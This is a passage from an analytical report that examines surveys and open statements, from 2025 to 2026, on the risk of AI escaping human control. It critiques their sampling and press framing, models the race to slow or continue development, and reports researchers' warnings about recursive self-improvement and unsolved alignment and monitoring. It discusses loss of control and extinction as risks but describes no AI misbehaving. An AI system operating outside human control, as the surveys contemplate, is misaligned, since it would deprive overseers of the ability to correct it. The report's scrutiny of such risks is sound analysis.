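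They were not typical security officials, however. Fifty-five per cent listed technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, and 85% worked on the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important issue. IST's chief executive and a retired general are less careful in the foreword, where they say the sample size was designed to avoid bias in either direction. Sample size can't prevent bias. If IST had recruited 1,000 people through the same networks, it would have reduced random error but kept the same slant.

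The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, supported the survey and was IST's partner in the wider project. IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, and staff of the Forecasting Research Institute helped to design the questions and write the report. The sponsor is more likely to have influenced the choice of subject than the conclusions, because it was worried about people losing control of AI and so had good reason to fund a survey that asks about it.

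The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, but respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. Most respondents also put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. They evidently didn't think that losing control would usually lead to extinction, and some may have been thinking of a single rogue system that does limited damage. A writer can portray security experts as alarmed or calm by choosing which of the two answers to report.

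IST's respondents also expected AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts did, with a median of 2032 compared with LEAP's 2050 that spring. Differences in who was recruited and in how AGI was defined may each explain part of the gap. IST asked about systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. LEAP asked about a system that could outdo most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost, and more than half of the panel had to agree that it existed. Nobody gave both questions to the same people, so the two causes can't be separated.

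The most quoted result from IST concerns acceptable risk. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2050, and gave the highest chance they thought society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both questions, and many of the others declined to name a limit. Of the 56, 61% put the actual risk in the same range as their limit or a higher one. That is about 34 people, fewer than a third of all respondents, and it includes nine whose two answers fell in the same range and who may have thought the risk slightly below their limit.

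Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state in the main text that the 61% covers only people who answered both questions. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts". It also presents the median probability of losing control as a share of people, reporting that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". A median of 33% means that half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or more, and the release does not give the number who thought it more likely than not.

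## Statements on superintelligence and on the pace of AI, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, campaigners and AI company staff published four statements with broader or more specific aims than the 2023 sentence on extinction. In September 2026, some of the researchers building the most capable systems began to argue publicly about whether to slow AI development.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

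The journalist Maria Ressa announced the first of these statements, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at a UN meeting on 22 September 2025. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers were the French safety group CeSIA, The Future Society, and the research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The launch list alone included ten Nobel laureates. Other signatories include the Chinese company Z.ai, senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social effects.

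The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It did not specify the lines. The organisers suggest examples, such as never letting AI launch nuclear weapons, score citizens' behaviour or pass itself off as human, but say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

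People worried about surveillance and people worried about losing control of AI could therefore both sign the Global Call. Stix and Maas had hoped for this kind of alliance, but they also wanted it tied to particular policies. Endorsing the Global Call does not yet commit a government to any limit, whereas the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had named five red lines that a government could accept or reject individually.

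The organisers present red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They mean this as an advantage, but Dang uses the same phrase to criticise the search for consensus. The Paris Call of November 2026 sets no shared limits on risk, which shows that states may be able to agree on very little.

### A prohibition that depends on consensus

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement makes no claim about what most scientists believe now.

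Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By late July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 people who had signed through the campaign group Ekō. A list this open is evidence of public support, but it is weak evidence of how common the view is among AI researchers.

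Under the October statement's condition, expert disagreement about the danger is a reason to keep the ban, whereas opponents of regulation often cite such disagreement as a reason for governments to wait. If 70% of researchers thought that companies could build superintelligence safely and 30% did not, the ban would presumably stay, and a determined minority could prolong it. Supporters can reply that a mistake might be impossible to undo, so the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to build the technology.

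The statement does not specify who would certify the consensus, and none of the obvious candidates fits well. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and its 2026 summary does not show how many experts hold each view. Governments appoint the UN panel's members through the General Assembly, and would argue over the appointments if the panel's verdict could lift a ban. A special conference could vote, but whoever chose the participants could largely determine the result, as the 90% rule at Asilomar showed.

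To prove that at least 80% of a group of researchers agree, a survey would need replies from at least 80% of them, even if every respondent agreed. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. A certifier could accept weaker evidence by assuming that non-respondents think like respondents, but opponents of the decision would dispute that assumption.

The wording creates a further difficulty because it requires a consensus that developers *will* build superintelligence safely. Computer scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that every company would use it. Whether companies would use it is a question about competition, law and human behaviour, so experts on machine learning could not settle it alone.

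Regulators place a similar burden of proof on drug makers, but they judge the results of clinical trials and do not wait for pharmacologists to agree. An AI regulator could work the same way if there were a convincing test of whether a superintelligent system was controllable. The signatories' reference to consensus partly substitutes for that missing test.

Public buy-in is easier to measure. Three days before the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and a majority did not support developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute wanted a ban, so its wording deserves scrutiny, but a later poll by a news agency and a research centre found similar unease. *Most Americans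 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, the October statement sets no threshold for buy-in and does not specify which countries' citizens would count.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, is also more relevant to public support than to science. Its stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of AI. The 42 organisations displayed as supporters include groups that share few other political causes, such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

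An organisation's endorsement is harder to interpret than a person's signature. A union's leaders can endorse a declaration without asking its members, so the endorsement does not show that all the members support it. The endorsing organisations, which include the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, ControlAI and David Krueger's nonprofit Evitable, also overlap with those behind other statements.

### What the companies' employees requested

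On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. The statement's page soon listed 1,171, and on 29 July Nolan (2026) reported a higher figure in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) opens by saying that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight. They add that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together.

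They therefore ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control how fast automated AI development advances. They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they set no date or level of capability at which anyone should.

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Few people at the leading laboratories signed the 2023 pause letter. More may have signed in 2026 partly because they were more worried, but the new request was also much easier for a company to accept because it required no change to anyone's training schedule.

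The four statements drew on quite different populations.

| Statement | Main aim | Who signed or endorsed it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | People and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" | Over 300 people and 90 organisations |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition, with two conditions for lifting it | Scientists, public figures and the general public | 71,390 |
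| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Keeping humans in charge of AI | Unions, faith groups and campaign groups, among others | 42 organisations |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for developing tools to control the pace of automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,171 |

Some people signed more than one statement. Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed both the Global Call and the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. So did Dawn Song, who helped plan the Singapore meetings. The Global Call lists her as a Berkeley professor, and *Pacing the Frontier* lists her as a vice-president at Meta. A reader who treated one list as academic opinion and the other as industry opinion would count her in both.

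The statement lists signatories' employers but not how many people those companies employ, so it can't be used alone to calculate what share of staff signed. Google's parent company alone employs well over 100,000 people, so the signatories are a small minority of all the companies' employees. The share of frontier model developers who signed would be more informative, but the statement doesn't give their number either. Suppose every signatory develops frontier models. If there were hypothetically 5,000 such developers, 23% would have signed, and if there were 10,000, 12% would have. The signatories would be a majority only if there were fewer than 2,342. The statement doesn't indicate which of the two hypothetical totals is closer to the real one.

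The share would be hard to interpret even with exact headcounts. Anthropic's chief executive signed, which could have reassured employees that signing was safe or made them feel they ought to. Some people elsewhere may have agreed with the text but declined to comment publicly on their employer's business.

### Tools, a plan or a slowdown

SiliconANGLE's headline, about tools that "can slow" model development, is close to the request, although its article also describes a new approach to regulation, which the statement does not mention. Nolan's headline says the employees are seeking help with "an AI slowdown plan", which suggests that they intend to slow down, whereas the signatories wanted an option they might never use. But Nolan explains in the article that they were not asking any company to slow down at the moment.

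Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, saw "strong consensus on this point" among rival companies. Both descriptions fit the statement's text, but the signatories' comments show that some of them wanted more.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the development of self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic valued American support for the effort as a defence of "the liberties of the free world".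 People who think the world must slow down and people who mainly want the United States to lead can agree that these mechanisms should exist, but they may well disagree about when to use them.

The page has 76 personal comments, about one for every 15 signatories. People with strong opinions are probably more likely to write one, so the comments show the range of views better than how common each view is. The organisers could have asked every signatory one more question, such as whether companies should slow down this year.

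A simple model helps explain why people who want to slow down might ask for tools first. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and one of them values the outcomes as follows, on an invented scale.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2 | 1 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Slowing is better when 3*q* > 1 + *q*, that is, when *q* is above one half. Two companies with these preferences could both race out of mutual distrust, although each would rather that both slowed. Reliable monitoring would solve this problem by letting each see that the other was slowing.

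Now suppose racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner gains a decisive lead. Racing is then worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, which exceeds 3*q* whatever the rival does. Monitoring alone no longer helps, and somebody must also penalize the racing company by more than 1. So whether the "technical and governance tools" need to include enforcement depends partly on how much a company thinks it would gain by being first.

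In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to examine how one party should decide whether to start recursive self-improvement when another faces the same choice. Nobody knows the real numbers for such a game, and Conitzer argues that people do not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. Two signatories may support the same tools even if one thinks racing would win the market and the other thinks it would destroy everyone.

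### Twenty-five researchers on automating their own work

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers about the same danger for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, the year before the July statement, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people, and 25 agreed, a response rate of 14%. Seven were working at frontier companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry.

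The team found seven of the interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from relevant conference workshops, and the remaining ten came through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. The interviewers asked for names of people who might disagree, and they included critics of the idea. But they were looking for researchers who had thought about it, so the sample cannot show how worried AI researchers in general are. Field and colleagues say they draw no conclusion about consensus.

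According to the study's abstract, 20 of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the same study but, based on one of its charts, counts 14 of 25 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The two figures may reflect different ways of grouping the answers. Both are majorities, but 80% sounds much closer to consensus than 56%.

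The abstract also differs in emphasis from the results when it presents the concentration of power as one of the two concerns interviewees raised most often. In the results, six interviewees raised it, while 18 worried that automated research would amplify other risks from AI and 17 that society would adapt too slowly. Small differences between the counts mean little, because Field identified the themes in the interviews without a second coder to check for agreement. Anthropic's model Claude classified people's positions for the charts.

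*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later essay about the interviews, opens with the claim that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating their own job "above all others". That claim is broader than the interview evidence, since only seven interviewees worked at those companies.

The interviewees agreed more about the process than about its speed. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and later runs research projects by itself. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement. But 16 transcripts include doubts about explosive growth, for reasons such as limited computing power or the difficulty of telling good research ideas from bad ones.

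Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Interviewees explained this difference in several ways. A former company researcher thought that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Others said that believers leave universities for the companies, and that companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

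Company staff may agree because they know more, which would give their views extra weight, or because believers choose to work there, which would make their agreement much less informative. Both explanations are probably partly true. Events since the interviews support the company researchers' view of the pace of progress. One PhD student had doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking research ideas, and within about a year an OpenAI model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Amodei, whom *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes, wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic".

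The July statement could not show this divide, because only company employees signed it. University researchers asked to sign a similar statement might have objected more often to its premise that explosive progress is a real risk.

The interviewees disagreed about red lines just as the Global Call's organisers were launching a campaign for them. One forecasting researcher explained why the organisers might have avoided naming any: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A regulator can check whether a model has passed a test, but a model that passes might be harmless. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to define because programmers have used software to improve software for decades. One company researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare".

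Some interviewees preferred requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research. Field and colleagues write in the abstract that almost all favoured transparency measures, but in the results only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Reporting rules may be easier to agree on than a limit, because people who disagree about where danger begins can all want to know what the companies are doing. The reports would also supply some of the information that any later system for pacing development would need.

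### From an option to an argument, September to December 2026

The debate changed within a week in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday, announced on the Sunday that it had created an "automated research intern", and revealed the Millennium Prize proof two days later. Pachocki wrote in an essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In July he had signed a request for the option to buy time, but he now thought companies would soon have to slow down.

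On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI and said of the two companies, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because the company believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Hours before the resignation, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast" and was not sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

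Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was "trying its best". Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon left the company and Hubinger stayed. Both could have signed a joint statement about the risk, and it would not have shown that difference.

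Other researchers gave similar warnings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2023 statement, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reports Christiano's warning under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, although people could lose control of AI without dying out, as most of the security experts in IST's survey evidently assumed.

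These personal statements are more informative than a jointly signed sentence because some give a probability and a time frame. They are still a poor sample, since journalists quote the people who speak up. According to Common Dreams, Coxon also claimed that many colleagues in the industry privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". This claim of consensus rests on private conversations, and an anonymous survey of company staff could test it.

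By mid-September, reporters were describing a stronger demand than the July request. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thought slowing the race might be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* applies the title of the employees' statement to new calls by chief executives for a slowdown. Some leaders had moved beyond the July text, so the headlines were partly right. But using the old title for the new demand makes it look as though more than 1,000 employees had signed a call to slow down.

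The employees had addressed their request to the US government, which rejected a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the model above, his view corresponds to a near-zero chance that the rival slows, which makes racing the better choice under either set of payoffs. According to TechRadar, China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". Bessent's answer is compatible with building the tools that the employees had requested, and is arguably a reason to build them, since neither country will trust the other to slow down if it cannot check.

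Legislation was a further source of disagreement. In October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, because the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, which it called "not precise enough". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies often told the public one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

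People also disagreed about who should act first. Schulman had wanted companies to begin voluntarily, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted the time for security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

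If that estimate is right, Amodei's decision supports both sides of the argument among the signatories. It shows that a leading company can slow part of its work without waiting for a treaty, contrary to the most pessimistic accounts of competition. It also shows that one company's delay achieves little while the others continue. The signatories who have spoken since July still broadly share the statement's premise that automated research could advance faster than people can oversee it. They disagree about whether it is time to slow down, how much a company should do alone, and how much power a government should have to stop it.

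### The survey reported in November

On 7 November, Sandle reported that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. He cited the new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If the result holds for the field, the September calls had much wider support among researchers than the 2023 pause letter did.

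Searches of news sites and research archives did not turn up the original survey, so its sampling frame, response rate and exact question are unknown, as is when researchers answered it. The date matters because researchers might have answered differently after Coxon's resignation than in the spring.

The nearest comparison is the AI Impacts survey of 2023, in which 35% of respondents preferred slower progress over the next five years. A rise from 35% to more than half in three years would be large but plausible, given how quickly AI advanced. But AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. A question about whether to slow or stop frontier development might attract more support even if nobody had changed their mind, because it covers only the most capable systems. The new survey may also have sampled a different part of the field. If its respondents were mainly company staff or safety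 researchers, that could explain the entire rise.
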